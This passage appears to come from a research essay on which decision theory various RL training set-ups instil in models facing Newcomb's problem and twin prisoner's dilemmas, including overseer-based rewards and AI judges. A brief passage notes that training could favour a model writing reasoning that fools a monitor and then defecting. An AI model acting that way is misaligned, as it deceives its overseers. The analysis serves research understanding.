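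Groups with more cooperators do earn more. If k of the 16 cooperate, the group's average reward is k/16. But subtracting that average removes the difference between groups, so a group produces no update if everyone cooperates, just as it produces none if everyone defects. At p = 0.99, about 85% of groups contain no defector and so produce no update, while the rest push the model towards defection.

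Using raw scores instead wouldn't remove the push towards defection. A group of 16 cooperators would then push towards cooperation, but the mixed groups would outweigh it on average, and the training would be much noisier. Pairing the samples off instead of letting each play all the others also adds noise. In a group of two cooperators and two defectors, one of the three possible pairings puts the two cooperators together, so they get 1 each, the defectors get 0, and the update favours cooperation. The other two pairings give each cooperator −1 and each defector 2, so the average update still favours defection.

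PPO doesn't restore the response term either. It reuses a batch of samples for several updates, weights each sample by how much its probability has changed since sampling, and limits the effect of that change. The rewards are still the ones the old policy received. One participant in the discussion of the note described PPO as evidential decision theory with a tickle defence, but an agent that fits that description would also defect in this game.

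For a language model, the sampled "action" is a whole answer, often including pages of reasoning before the choice, and the update raises or lowers the probability of all of it. If the model defects after an argument from dominance and cooperates after an argument about copies, training reinforces the dominance argument along with the defection.

### Why average reward can fall

A policy that cooperates with probability p earns 2q − p on average against a fixed opponent that cooperates with probability q, so lowering p raises its average reward whatever q is. In self-play, however, q falls together with p.

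| Probability p of cooperating | Reward against the starting policy (q = 0.9) | Self-play reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (start) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 (end) | 1.7 | 0.1 |

Each update improves the policy against the copies it has just played, but the next round's copies have the update too. The final policy would therefore score 0.8 points more than the starting policy against the same opponent, even though the average reward fell by 0.8 points during training.

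This happened in the Kimi training, and readers of the note disagreed about what it means. One argued that if the reward goes down, the training algorithm has failed catastrophically, much as if a next-token predictor's loss rose over training. Another replied with a case in which rising loss is harmless. Suppose a developer samples text from a model, keeps the top-scoring 10%, trains the model to predict those samples, and repeats. The model could lower its future loss by writing very predictable text, such as a row of dashes, but this training doesn't push it to do so. If the best-scoring text is hard to predict, the loss will rise over the rounds, and the developer should be happy with that.

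The reply is right that a learner's influence on its own future data often shouldn't count as success, but that doesn't justify ignoring the influence in the twin dilemma, where a developer would presumably want the copies to earn more. The lost reward matters to that developer even if the code contains no mistake. The drop in reward may also be hard to notice, because in more realistic multi-agent training the copies would usually be improving at some main task at the same time. A contributor to the discussion expected total reward to rise anyway.

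### Why the random draw carries no information

All of this depends on comparing samples from the same weights. Once the weights are fixed, the copy's move depends only on its own random draw. Knowing that a sample cooperated therefore gives no further information about the copy, and P(s | a, π) = P(s | π). The formulas for EDT and CDT then agree, and both favour defection. If the two copies shared their random numbers and so always made the same move, a cooperating sample would earn 1 and a defecting sample 0, and the same estimator would push towards cooperation.

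Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, make a more general argument of this kind. Visits to the doctor are correlated with illness, but avoiding the doctor doesn't make anyone healthier. A correlation between an action and a later outcome can mislead a learner when both have a common cause that the learner doesn't observe, called a confounder. Schulte and Poupart show that if the learner accounts for all the direct causes of an action, the outcome's probability given the action equals its probability when someone sets the action from outside. They argue that an agent learning online, from its own experience, has access to all the causes of its own actions, so the rewards it observes after an action are unbiased evidence of what the action causes.

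Learning from other agents' recorded behaviour is different, because the learner may not see everything that influenced their actions. In one example, a football player shoots only when he is healthy and close to the goal, and scores only if the goalkeeper is unfit. The player and the goalkeeper are each healthy half the time, independently of each other. A coach who can't observe the player's health sees that half of the shots from close range go in. But if the coach orders a player to shoot from close range, the chance of scoring is only a quarter, because the player will be unfit half the time. A healthy player who knows his own condition would estimate one half whether he chose to shoot or was ordered to. Recorded data is not always misleading. AlphaGo first trained on games by human masters, but it could see everything on the board that was relevant to their moves.

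In a Newcomb-like problem, the policy is a common cause of the agent's action and the prediction or the copy's move. Training on fresh samples holds this cause constant. A log that mixes samples from different stages of training does not. Suppose a log contains equally many games from a checkpoint with p = 0.9 and one with p = 0.1, each playing against copies of itself:

| Source of the games | Average reward for cooperating | Average reward for defecting |
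|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint with p = 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Checkpoint with p = 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Both, pooled | 0.64 | 0.36 |

Defecting earns one point more at each checkpoint, but cooperating looks better in the pooled log because most cooperators played against other cooperators. A learner that didn't know which checkpoint each game came from would conclude that cooperating earns more. Schulte and Poupart classify learning from an agent's own stored experience as online, because all the past policies acted on the same observations. Sharing observations is enough in ordinary tasks, but not when the environment responds to the policy itself. The ε-greedy learner in the previous section that kept returning to one-boxing also averaged its rewards over many past policies.

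The coach would be wrong to trust the correlation, because ordering an injured player to shoot doesn't heal him. It's less obvious that the learner with the pooled log would be wrong to trust it, because if the learner starts to cooperate and its future copies run on the same weights, it will earn 1 per game instead of 0.

A model reasoning about its choice may not know its own p, even though training compares samples that all share it. The Kimi note works out when EDT would then recommend cooperation. If the model considers every value of p equally likely, its cooperation raises the probability that the copy cooperates from 1/2 to 2/3. EDT requires 3/4 with these payoffs, so it recommends defecting. If the model thinks p is probably close to 0 or 1, its move is stronger evidence and EDT can recommend cooperating. So a model may have a good evidential argument for cooperating, given what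 it knows, but training will still make it less likely to produce that argument.

### Stable policies, optimal policies and restoring the term

Performative prediction, which Juan Perdomo and colleagues formalised in 2020, studies the same gap in supervised learning, where deploying a model can change the data it predicts. Basu and colleagues give the example of a bank whose loan approval rate gradually changes the average credit score of its applicants. The best approval rule for the bank's current applicants generally differs from the rule that will do best once the applicants have changed in response to it.

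In the twin dilemma, always defecting is stable, because it is the best reply to a copy that defects, and it earns 0. Always cooperating is optimal and earns 1. Basu and colleagues split the difference between two such policies into two parts, which here work out as follows:

- Switching from defection to cooperation while the copy still defects changes the reward from 0 to −1, a loss of 1.
- Having the copy switch as well changes it from −1 to +1, a gain of 2.

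A method that seeks stability counts only the loss of 1, so it never leaves defection.

Mandal proves that a policy is locally stable exactly when following the policy gradient, computed with the environment held fixed, cannot improve it. In a one-decision problem, the locally stable policies are the strongly ratifiable ones, so policy-gradient methods and value learners have the same resting points, apart from policies that have stopped sampling some of the actions. A gradient method is not guaranteed to reach a resting point. But Mandal and colleagues extend their convergence result for retraining to learners that take only gradient steps, for performative problems that meet certain conditions.

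Two recent papers restore the response term to the gradient. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* estimates the full gradient without a formula for how the environment responds. It does this by trying slightly different policies, letting the environment respond to each, and comparing the total rewards. In the twin dilemma, trying p = 0.51 and p = 0.49 yields self-play rewards of 0.51 and 0.49, which give the correct slope of +1.

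The paper proves that this method reaches the best policy if the objective includes a bonus for acting randomly that is large enough relative to how strongly the environment responds. The bonus also changes which policy is best. In the twin dilemma, if the bonus has the same weight as the reward, the best policy cooperates only about 73% of the time.

Basu and colleagues instead compute the two extra terms and add them to the standard update. They tested their algorithm in a gridworld, a small artificial environment, over 1,000 iterations and 20 random seeds. Its average return rose from around 0 to around 18. One of the stability-seeking methods they compared it with soon stopped changing and stayed near 0.

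Their theoretical guarantee is much weaker than this result. Even for the class of environments they analyse most closely, it allows a shortfall of the order of R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest possible reward per step and γ is the discount factor. Returns range from −R/(1 − γ) to R/(1 − γ), so a policy could fall short by about half that range and still satisfy the guarantee.

Both methods have so far been worked out only for problems with few states and actions, and Basu and colleagues say that the gridworld is the only available benchmark. Their approach also requires derivatives of the environment's response with respect to the policy's weights, which nobody has for human drivers. The developer does have them for copies of a language model, because the copy's move comes from the same network. Giving each copy the team's total reward has the same effect on average.

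## Training set-ups that favour one-boxing and cooperation

Oesterheld (2018) argues in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* that the simplest kind of learning leads to EDT. Decision theories are hard to test because nobody can observe what an agent would have earned if it had chosen differently in the same situation. But a learner that meets a Newcomb-like problem can do whatever was followed by high rewards in earlier problems with a similar structure. This rule is usually called the law of effect, and Oesterheld shows that an agent that adopts it behaves as EDT recommends.

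He describes the proof as trivial. The average reward that followed an action in the past estimates E[u | a], the quantity EDT maximises. Someone who has watched a thousand people choose in front of a good predictor will have seen most one-boxers leave with a million and most two-boxers with a thousand. If she follows the rule, she will take one box, and she doesn't need a theory of why the choices and the boxes' contents were correlated.

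Three years later, Oesterheld and three co-authors proved that a value learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, which in Newcomb's problem means two-boxing. This is consistent with the earlier result that the law of effect, repeating whatever has earned the most reward, leads to EDT. A value learner follows that law too, but EDT recommends one-boxing only if one-boxing and full boxes went together in the record of past choices. If every entry in the record comes from one policy and the predictor knows only that policy's probabilities, the sampled choice carries no information about whether the box is full, so EDT also recommends two-boxing.

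Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, argue for one-boxing using a model of evolution rather than individual learning. They randomly match players from a population of predictors with players from a population of "predictees". Predictees who take their own predictability into account when calculating expected utilities choose one box, while those who ignore it choose both. Evolution favours the one-boxers when the predictors can see which type they face.

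Suppose the opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box 5, and each type reproduces in proportion to its earnings. One-boxers earn 10 and two-boxers 5, so the ratio of one-boxers to two-boxers doubles each generation, and one-boxers grow from 1% of the population to a majority in seven generations. Albert and Heiner add an explicit causal analysis to show that they make no unusual assumptions about causation. A player's type causes both the prediction and the choice, so a causal decision theorist could accept the result as a claim about which dispositions spread. The result depends on the predictors identifying types correctly, because a mutant that looked like a one-boxer but took both boxes would earn 15, and its descendants would take over the population.

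### What the environment responds to and what training scores

Whether a set-up favours one-boxing depends mostly on whether the environment responds to the sampled action or to the policy, and on whether training scores actions or whole policies.

Suppose the predictor guesses the action itself and is right 90% of the time, whatever the agent's policy is. One-boxing then earns 9 on average, and two-boxing earns 0.1 × 10 + 5 = 6. These averages don't depend on the policy, so the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process with one state. A value learner that keeps exploring will estimate 9 and 6 and take one box, and a policy-gradient method will also make one-boxing more likely. With these payoffs, one-boxing earns more on average whenever the predictor is right more than 75% of the time. The learner can't distinguish this problem from one in which taking one box makes the money appear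 if it has only the rewards to go on.

Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran this kind of experiment. They imagined an underwater robot that must decide whether to repair an oil leak while a partner it can't communicate with faces a second leak. In their Newcomb version, the payoffs depend on a prediction:

| | Predicted to repair | Predicted not to repair |
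|---|---|---|
| Repair | −2,000 | −4,000 |
| Don't repair | −1,000 | −3,000 |

Skipping the repair saves 1,000 in either column, so repairing corresponds to one-boxing. Repairing has the higher expected payoff if the prediction is right more than 75% of the time. Meyer and colleagues trained a standard value learner, SARSA, for 10,000 rounds at each level of accuracy and averaged 50 runs. It learned to repair when accuracy was high and not to when accuracy was low, and it chose more or less at random near 75%. A learner that averaged its past payoffs behaved the same way and came even closer to the expected-utility solution. The convergence theorem for value learners also covers SARSA. SARSA one-boxes here because the simulated prediction matches the sampled action at a fixed rate.

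A predictor can only guess a random draw this well if she knows more than the agent's probabilities. She might have the seed of its random number generator, or the agent might not randomise at all. Bell and colleagues consider a predictor of the policy more realistic for AI, because a program can at least act pseudo-randomly, while anyone with the source code can work out its probabilities. Language models are a partial exception. Their sampled answers often include reasoning before the choice, and a monitor that reads it and then fills the box is responding to the sample. Training would favour reasoning that leads the monitor to predict one-boxing. If the monitor is easy to fool, training would also favour taking both boxes afterwards.

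If the predictor learns from past rounds, the agent's choice in one round causes the prediction in the next. Suppose she always expects the agent to repeat its last choice. Two-boxing then gains 5 now and loses 10 in the next round, so an agent with a discount factor above one half does better by always one-boxing, and CDT recommends this too. Training will find this policy only if an episode includes the later rounds. If each round is a separate episode, training doesn't count the next-round loss against the choice that caused it.

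Casper (2020) argues in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* that learning signals containing only facts about what happened push an agent towards EDT, while signals that also include counterfactuals push it towards CDT. The claim about counterfactuals seems right. Even with the 90% predictor, a learner that is told what the other choice would have yielded, with the same box contents, will find that two-boxing yields 5 more every time. Casper notes that imagined counterfactuals would be enough, so an agent that trains partly on simulated alternatives could also learn to two-box. The claim about facts alone is too broad, because the value learners in the convergence theorem receive only facts and still move towards two-boxing when the predictor reads their policy.

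The table below sorts the main cases by these two questions. "Action" means that the environment responds to the particular action drawn, and "Policy" means that it responds only to the probabilities.

| Set-up | Environment responds to | Training scores | Favoured choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, action guessed with 90% accuracy | Action | Actions | One-boxing |
| Newcomb's problem, predictor knows the probabilities | Policy | Actions | Two-boxing |
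| Newcomb's problem, predictor knows the probabilities | Policy | Policies | One-boxing |
| Twin dilemma, copies draw separately | Policy | Actions | Defection |
| Twin dilemma, copies share random numbers | Action | Actions | Cooperation |
| Twin dilemma, copies run the same trial policy | Policy | Policies | Cooperation |

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies are a family of methods that score whole policies. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) put them forward as a substitute for the usual algorithms. In a basic version, each update has three steps:

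1. Make several trial versions of the network by adding random noise εᵢ, scaled by a small number σ, to the weights θ.
2. Run each version for one or more complete episodes and record its total reward Fᵢ.
3. Move θ in the direction of the noise that scored well, in proportion to Σ Fᵢ · εᵢ.

The method credits reward to whole versions of the agent rather than to individual actions. In Newcomb's problem with boxes worth 10 and 5, a version that one-boxes with probability p earns 5 + 5p on average. Suppose the noise produces one version with p = 0.55 and another with p = 0.45. The predictor fills the box according to each version's own probabilities, so they earn 7.75 and 7.25, and the update increases one-boxing. Two-boxing still earns 5 more within each version, but the update only compares scores between versions. Those scores include the predictor's response to each version's probabilities,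 which ordinary policy gradients leave out.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, whether training favours cooperation depends on which weights the copy runs. If the copy's weights have the same noise added as the player's, each version's score is its self-play reward, so the update favours cooperation. If the copy instead runs the original weights and cooperates half the time, a version that cooperates with probability 0.55 earns 0.45 and one that cooperates with probability 0.45 earns 0.55, so the update favours defection. Giving the copy separate noise has the same effect on average, because the copy's cooperation doesn't vary with the player's. A developer who switched from policy gradients to evolution strategies would therefore still train defectors if the trial versions played each other.

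In the self-driving example, the maker's daily comparisons score actions. To score policies, the maker could assign one style to each town, wait for the drivers there to get used to it, and then compare towns. Mixing styles within a town would fail for the same reason as separate noise in the twin dilemma. The town experiment takes longer and yields fewer data points, as scoring policies generally does when the environment responds slowly.

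Scoring whole policies gives the correct local gradient, but doesn't guarantee that training finds the best policy. In the Coordination Game, two copies of an agent earn 2 points each if both choose a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. A policy that chooses a with probability x therefore earns each copy 2x² + (1 − x)² on average. This falls as x rises from 0 to ⅓, and increases after that. Training therefore returns to "always b" after a small change in the policy, even when both copies share the change.

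### Selection between groups

Selection between separately trained models can produce larger changes in policy. Suppose a developer trains several models, each playing only against its own copies, and keeps the one with the highest average reward. In the twin dilemma, a model that cooperates with probability p earns p against itself, so the developer keeps the most cooperative model. In the Coordination Game, the developer keeps a model that always chooses a over one that always chooses b, even though their policies are far apart.

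This selection weakens if the groups mix. Suppose a group cooperates with probability p and plays a share m of its games against outsiders, who cooperate with probability q. It earns (1 − m) · p + m · (2q − p) per game, which changes at a rate of 1 − 2m as p rises, so selection favours the more cooperative group only if fewer than half of its games are against outsiders. Comparing candidate models by their self-play rewards (m = 0) would therefore pick cooperators, while a tournament in which the same models play only each other, never copies of themselves (m = 1), would pick defectors.

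Ordinary training may also continue within each group, where it still favours defection. The outcome then depends on how far each model moves towards defection between rounds of selection and on how much the models differ. If they all start from the same weights and move equally far, selection has almost no effect. A developer can still apply a mild form of selection within one training run by keeping the checkpoint with the highest self-play reward. If that reward falls throughout training, as it does in the twin dilemma, that checkpoint is the starting one.

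### Shared rewards and shared randomness

Rewarding each copy with the sum of both payoffs also makes training favour cooperation over defection, with no change to the algorithm. In the twin dilemma, two cooperators receive a total of 2, a cooperator and a defector a total of 1, and two defectors nothing. Cooperating adds one point to the total whatever the other copy does, so a standard policy-gradient method reinforces it. If both copies' moves count as training samples, the two updates add up to the true gradient of the total reward.

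Meyer and colleagues compared individual and summed payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma version of their repair problem. With individual payoffs, a robot does better by not repairing, whatever its partner does. With summed payoffs, it does better by repairing, because the total loss is 4,000 if both robots repair, 5,000 if one does and 6,000 if neither does. The learners chose the better option in both conditions.

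Cooperation under a shared reward doesn't show that an agent has learned evidential reasoning. An agent that follows CDT and cares about the total also cooperates, because its action causes the copy to gain two points and itself to lose only one. The shared reward changes what the agent is rewarded for, so the cooperation may not carry over to a game with separate payoffs. Sharing rewards also doesn't help in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has no payoff to share, or in the Coordination Game, where both players already receive the same reward and can still get stuck on b.

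Shared randomness works differently, because it leaves the payoffs alone and makes the copy's move depend on the sampled action. Suppose the copies use the same random numbers in a share r of their games, and so make the same move in those games, and draw separately in the rest. Then:

- cooperating earns r + (1 − r)(2p − 1)
- defecting earns (1 − r) · 2p

The difference is 2r − 1, so training pushes towards cooperation when the copies share their randomness in more than half their games. The true slope of the self-play reward is +1 for every value of r. An ordinary policy gradient has the wrong sign when r is 0, averages zero when r is 1/2, and is correct when r is 1.

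A developer could make two copies of a language model choose alike by running them with the same prompt and the same random seed. Always picking the most likely next piece of text would also make them match, but then the learner wouldn't explore. The correlation may be fragile in either case, because even a small difference between the prompts, such as the player's name, could lead long chains of reasoning that start alike to end in different choices.

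### Learning and planning over whole policies

A value learner could estimate the reward for each policy rather than for each action. Bell and colleagues observe that most earlier work on learning in Newcomb-like problems, including that of Oesterheld and of Albert and Heiner, has the learner assign values to policies, or to whatever else the agent chooses. Such learners usually converge to the option with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. In Newcomb's problem, a learner that tried several values of p would find that the expected reward is 5 + 5p and move to p = 1.

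This is easy when the policy is a single probability, but hard when it is a network with billions of weights, because training can't try every policy and has to generalise from those it has tried. Bell and colleagues mention work from 2020 on networks that take a policy as input and predict its expected reward. They think this approach would in principle avoid the problems of ordinary value learning, but they leave open how practical it is.

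Aryal and colleagues (2026) built infra-Bayesian agents that plan over policies without having to learn the policies' values. The agents choose from a grid of candidate policies by comparing each one's worst case.

In their Newcomb experiment, a predictor with accuracy α reads the agent's probability p of one-boxing and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). This equals p when α = 1, and one half when α = 0.5, whatever the agent does. The opaque box contains 10 if the predictor predicts one-boxing, and the transparent box always contains 1, so the agent's expected reward has a slope of 20α − 11 in p. The slope is zero at α = 0.55, and in simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes the agent switched from two-boxing to one-boxing at that accuracy. A learner that compared sampled actions would be pushed towards two-boxing at every accuracy, because the predictor responds only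 to p and not to the action sampled.

The worst-case rule probably contributed nothing to this result, because with the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy known, choosing the policy with the highest ordinary expected value would have given the same answer. The rule mattered in another of their experiments, which was about caution and doesn't bear on one-boxing. In that experiment, the better of two options sometimes carried a small risk of a reward of −1,000. When almost all worlds were risky, a standard Bayesian agent that wrongly believed almost all were safe had a catastrophe rate of 65%, against 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. But when almost all worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent knew it, the infra-Bayesian agent's median shortfall from the best possible reward was 39.6, against 0.4 for the Bayesian agent.

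An agent could also treat itself as part of the world it predicts, learning one model of both its actions and its observations and using its possible actions as evidence about its copies. Suppose such an agent thinks that it and its copy each cooperate with the same probability, either 0.95 or 0.05, and finds the two values equally likely. Cooperating would then raise its probability that the copy cooperates to about 0.9, well above the level at which EDT recommends cooperation. However, after watching itself cooperate in 19 games out of 20, it would be almost certain that the probability is 0.95. It would learn almost nothing from one more move, so EDT would recommend defecting, as in the tickle defence. Self-prediction of this kind supports cooperation only while the agent remains unsure of its own inclinations, or has some other reason to treat its present choice as informative.

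### Parfit's hitchhiker and updatelessness

An agent that learns to one-box when the large box is opaque may still take both boxes when it can see that the large box is full. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor, who is 90% accurate, fills the large box if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. When it is full, taking it alone pays 10 and taking both pays 15, so a value learner learns to take both. It then earns 6 on average, while an agent that took only the large box when it was full, and both boxes otherwise, would average 9.5. The predictor is as accurate as before, but the agent now observes her prediction before it acts, so the result depends on whether the agent is updateless.

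Casper treats this problem as equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will take a stranded hitchhiker from the desert to town only if she predicts that he will pay her on arrival. Once he is in town, paying gains him nothing, so he should refuse according to both EDT and CDT. A driver who foresees this leaves him behind. An updateless hitchhiker pays because he follows the policy that was best before the driver decided.

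Casper argues that learning from a value function trains agents to refuse to pay, because the value of a state is the reward expected from that state onwards. When the hitchhiker reaches town, the rescue is already in the past, so it can't count in favour of paying. The argument applies to Q-learning, to SARSA, and to standard policy gradients that credit an action only with the rewards that come after it. Casper suggests that an agent would learn a form of updateless behaviour if the policy gradient credited each action with the reward for the whole episode, including earlier rewards.

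Whether that works depends again on what the driver predicts. Suppose the rescue is worth 10, paying costs 1, and the hitchhiker pays with probability p. If the driver foresees the action that will actually be sampled, for example by running the hitchhiker's program with the same random seed, the hitchhiker reaches town only when he is going to pay. Episodes in which he pays earn a total reward of 9, and episodes in which he is left in the desert earn 0. Training on the whole-episode reward therefore raises p, provided that the baseline includes the episodes in which he was stranded.

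Casper's suggestion fails if the driver knows only p, the hitchhiker's probability of paying, and rescues him with that probability. Hitchhikers who reach town get a total of 9 if they pay and 10 if they refuse. The rescue adds the same 10 to both totals, so including it only adds noise, and training still favours refusing. The policy earns an average of 10p − p², which is highest when he always pays. An evolution strategy would find that policy, because versions that pay more often are rescued more often.

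Casper also describes a harder problem, counterfactual mugging. A predictor flips a coin. On tails she asks the agent for $1. On heads she gives it $10, but only if she predicts that it would have paid on tails. With a perfect predictor, an agent that pays averages $4.50 and one that refuses averages nothing. Even then, crediting the whole episode doesn't help, because the $10 never arrives in an episode where the agent makes a choice. In tails episodes, paying earns −1 and refusing earns 0. A method that scores policies has to average each policy's reward over both outcomes of the coin before comparing policies. Evolution strategies do this if each trial version of the policy runs for enough episodes.

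The infra-Bayesian update rule addresses the same difficulty inside the agent. An ordinary Bayesian agent drops histories that an observation rules out, whereas Aryal and colleagues' agent adds their value to its later evaluations as a fixed amount, so that its later plans stay consistent with the ones it made at the start. Aryal and colleagues have so far implemented the agent only for problems with a single state, and leave multi-step decisions such as the hitchhiker's to future work.

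## When the reward is an overseer's estimate

In the set-ups so far, the reward was the game's payoff. But much of what a language model does has no payoff that a program can compute, so developers also train it on quality scores that people or other models give its answers. Oesterheld's 2019 paper on approval-directed agency provides a way to work out which decision theory such training favours.

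An approval-directed agent picks the action that it expects its overseer to score highest. Paul Christiano proposed the idea in 2014. Part of its appeal is that designers don't have to commit to a decision theory in advance. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* argues that if our best current decision theory recommends something recognisably repugnant, the overseer will disapprove of it. Oesterheld treats approval-directed agency as a model of reinforcement learning, with the overseer in the role of the reward function.

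### The agent's theory and the overseer's

In Oesterheld's causal model, the agent takes an action a. One part of the world's history can influence the action, and the action can influence another part. The overseer sees the action and may make an observation o of the world. She may have private information e about how to compute the reward, for example because some of her values are hard to express in a form the agent can use. She then gives a reward R, which is her estimate of U, a utility function that represents the designer's preferences about how the world turns out.

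She can compute this estimate in two ways:

Overseer using EDT: R = E[U | a, o, e]

Overseer using CDT: R = E[U | do(a), o, e]

The agent wants a high reward, and it can also compare its actions in two ways:

Agent using EDT: E[R | a]

Agent using CDT: E[R | do(a)]

So the system contains two decision theories, which may differ. Oesterheld asks which of them determines how the agent behaves with respect to U.

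An agent faces Newcomb's problem with the usual amounts and a predictor who is right 90% of the time. In one version, the overseer eventually sees how much money the agent made. The reward she gives is then that sum, whichever formula she uses, so her own view of Newcomb's problem doesn't affect the agent's choice. An EDT agent takes one box and a CDT agent takes both, just as they would if they cared about the money directly.

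In the other version, the money is secretly invested in something the overseer values but can't observe, so she can base her score only on the agent's choice. An overseer using EDT gives a score of 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing. An overseer using CDT who thinks the box is as likely to be full as empty gives 500,000 and 501,000. The agent's choice causes its score, so CDT and EDT agents both pick whichever action the overseer scores higher.

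| Agent | Overseer | Overseer sees the payoff | Overseer sees only the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| CDT | EDT | Two boxes | One box |
| EDT | CDT | One box | Two boxes |
| EDT | EDT | One box | One box |

Oesterheld mentions a whole class of cases like the second version, though that version may sound contrived. In these cases, the agent's decision is correlated with those of agents in far-away parts of the world, and the overseer can't check what those agents did.

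### Assumptions and proofs

Oesterheld proves the pattern in the table for any single decision that meets one of two conditions:

- The observation tells the overseer so much that the action adds nothing to her estimate: E[U | a, o, e] = E[U | o, e], and likewise with do(a) in place of a. The agent's theory then decides.
- The observation adds nothing to what the action tells her: E[U | a, o, e] = E[U | a, e], and likewise with do(a). The overseer's theory then decides.

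The proofs use the law of total expectation, by which the average of a better-informed estimate equals the less-informed one. If the agent and the overseer both use EDT, averaging the overseer's estimate over everything she might observe gives E[R | a] = E[U | a]. The agent therefore maximises E[U | a], as EDT prescribes. The same argument works if both use CDT, and neither case needs the conditions above.

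The conditions matter when the theories differ. Under the first condition, the overseer's two formulas give the same number, so the proof can replace her formula with the one that matches the agent's theory. Under the second, the score depends only on the action and her private information, which is independent of the action. Conditioning on the action and intervening on it therefore give the same expected score, so the agent's theory makes no difference.

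The first proof requires only that the overseer's two formulas agree. Suppose she sees what the predictor put in the opaque box but not what the agent earned. The agent's action still affects her estimate, but it no longer gives her evidence about what is in the box. The two formulas therefore agree, so the agent's decision theory determines its choice here too.

Oesterheld also assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. Suppose the agent knows that the predictor guesses at random, but an overseer using EDT still thinks the predictor is 90% accurate. The agent will take one box because the overseer will reward that more highly, although EDT would recommend taking both boxes given what the agent knows. Arbital argues that the overseer needs to know everything the AI knows but doesn't need to know more. For example, to train an AI to choose the box with a diamond in it, the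 overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond, given the AI's evidence.

### Overseers who see some of both

Real overseers will often use both the action and what they see of the world. Oesterheld doesn't analyse these mixed cases in detail, but we can work out a simple one from his results. Suppose the boxes are worth 10 and 5 and the predictor is 90% accurate. EDT then favours one-boxing by 3 (9 against 6), and CDT favours two-boxing by 5. The overseer checks the payoff in a random share v of episodes and scores the action alone in the rest.

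If the overseer uses EDT and the agent uses CDT, the agent expects one-boxing to score 3(1 − v) − 5v more than two-boxing, so it one-boxes if she checks fewer than three eighths of the episodes. If she uses CDT and the agent uses EDT, the agent one-boxes if she checks more than five eighths.

These thresholds depend heavily on the stakes. With the original dollar amounts, EDT favours one-boxing by $799,000 and CDT favours two-boxing by only $1,000. A CDT agent with an EDT overseer would take one box unless the overseer checked the payoff in more than 799 out of 800 episodes.

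Oesterheld concludes that if developers want the overseer's judgement to settle questions of decision theory, they should have her assign the reward before she makes any new observations of the world. This makes the reward less accurate and may slow learning. He also concludes that if they want her to look at both the action and the world, they need to align her decision theory with the agent's.

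An overseer who accepts EDT may therefore prefer not to observe the payoffs. If she observes them and trains a CDT agent on them, the agent will learn to take both boxes even though every reward is accurate.

### The overseer who accepts CDT

An overseer who accepts CDT has a more awkward problem when she can see only the action. She accepts E[U | a] as a forecast of U but doesn't think an agent should use it to choose actions, and the agent will choose by whatever formula she uses to calculate the reward.

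Suppose the agent takes both boxes, and the overseer thinks this was the right choice. Her honest estimate of the payoff is $101,000, and it would have been $900,000 if the agent had taken one box. If she reports her honest estimates, she trains the agent to one-box, which she considers a mistake. To train it to two-box, she has to give two-boxing the higher score. If she scores two-boxing at 501,000 and one-boxing at 500,000, for example, she reports $400,000 more than she believes the agent made.

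Oesterheld thinks the overseer might reasonably choose the second option, because her main aim is arguably to get the agent to choose correctly. This seems right to me only in the sense that a reward is primarily a training signal and secondarily a report. Anyone who later reads the scores as forecasts will be badly misled.

### Human raters and AI judges

Oesterheld's result can be applied to language models, though his paper doesn't discuss them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the language model trains on the predictions. The reward model's input is usually just a prompt and an answer. If the prompt asks what to do in Newcomb's problem, there is no real box whose contents could affect the reward, so the overseer's decision theory should determine which answer is rewarded.

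The earlier calculation for policy gradients leads to the same conclusion. If a fixed judge scores each answer separately, the score doesn't depend on the policy, so the response term is zero and training favours whatever the judge scores highest.

In the market-stall game from the Kimi training, two instances of the model each hold or slash their price. Suppose a judge sees one vendor's price card but not the day's takings. The judge thinks the model holds the price either 95% or 5% of the time, and considers the two rates equally likely. A judge using EDT would then score holding at 0.81 and slashing at 0.19. In a group of 16 answers with 8 of each, holding would score 0.31 above the group's average. Under the game's own payoffs it would score 0.57 below, so training on the judge's scores would push the model towards holding instead of slashing.

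This depends on what else the judge is shown. If it reads all 16 answers together and 15 of them hold the price, it will put a probability near 1 on the model holding 95% of the time. One more card is then almost no evidence about the other vendor's choice, and the same judge would score slashing at 1.9 and holding at 0.9. This is the tickle defence again, applied to the judge. A developer who switched from scoring answers singly to scoring them in groups could unintentionally change which choice training favours.

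A judge can also end up using EDT without anyone choosing it. Suppose a developer trains a reward model to predict payoffs from actions, using the pooled log of two checkpoints described earlier. The reward model would learn to predict 0.64 for cooperating and 0.36 for defecting, and a policy trained on those predictions would learn to cooperate. If the developer instead kept refitting the reward model only on new games from the current policy, it would learn that defecting earns one point more, and training would again push the policy towards defecting.

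Human raters may disagree. If 60% of them approve only of one-boxing and 40% only of two-boxing, the average scores are 0.6 and 0.4. Maximising the average score means one-boxing every time, so a modest majority of raters can lead the model to give the same answer almost every time. Raters also may not be estimating expected utility, and might instead reward a confident tone or an argument they recognise. Oesterheld sets such rewards aside, but if a rater who gives them sees only the answer, training will still favour the answers she likes.

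AI judges have their own leanings, which can affect the rewards they give. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both named FDT as their favourite theory in every sample, so they might well reward cooperation with a copy. But *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* didn't test them as judges of such games, and a model's stated theory may not match how it scores.

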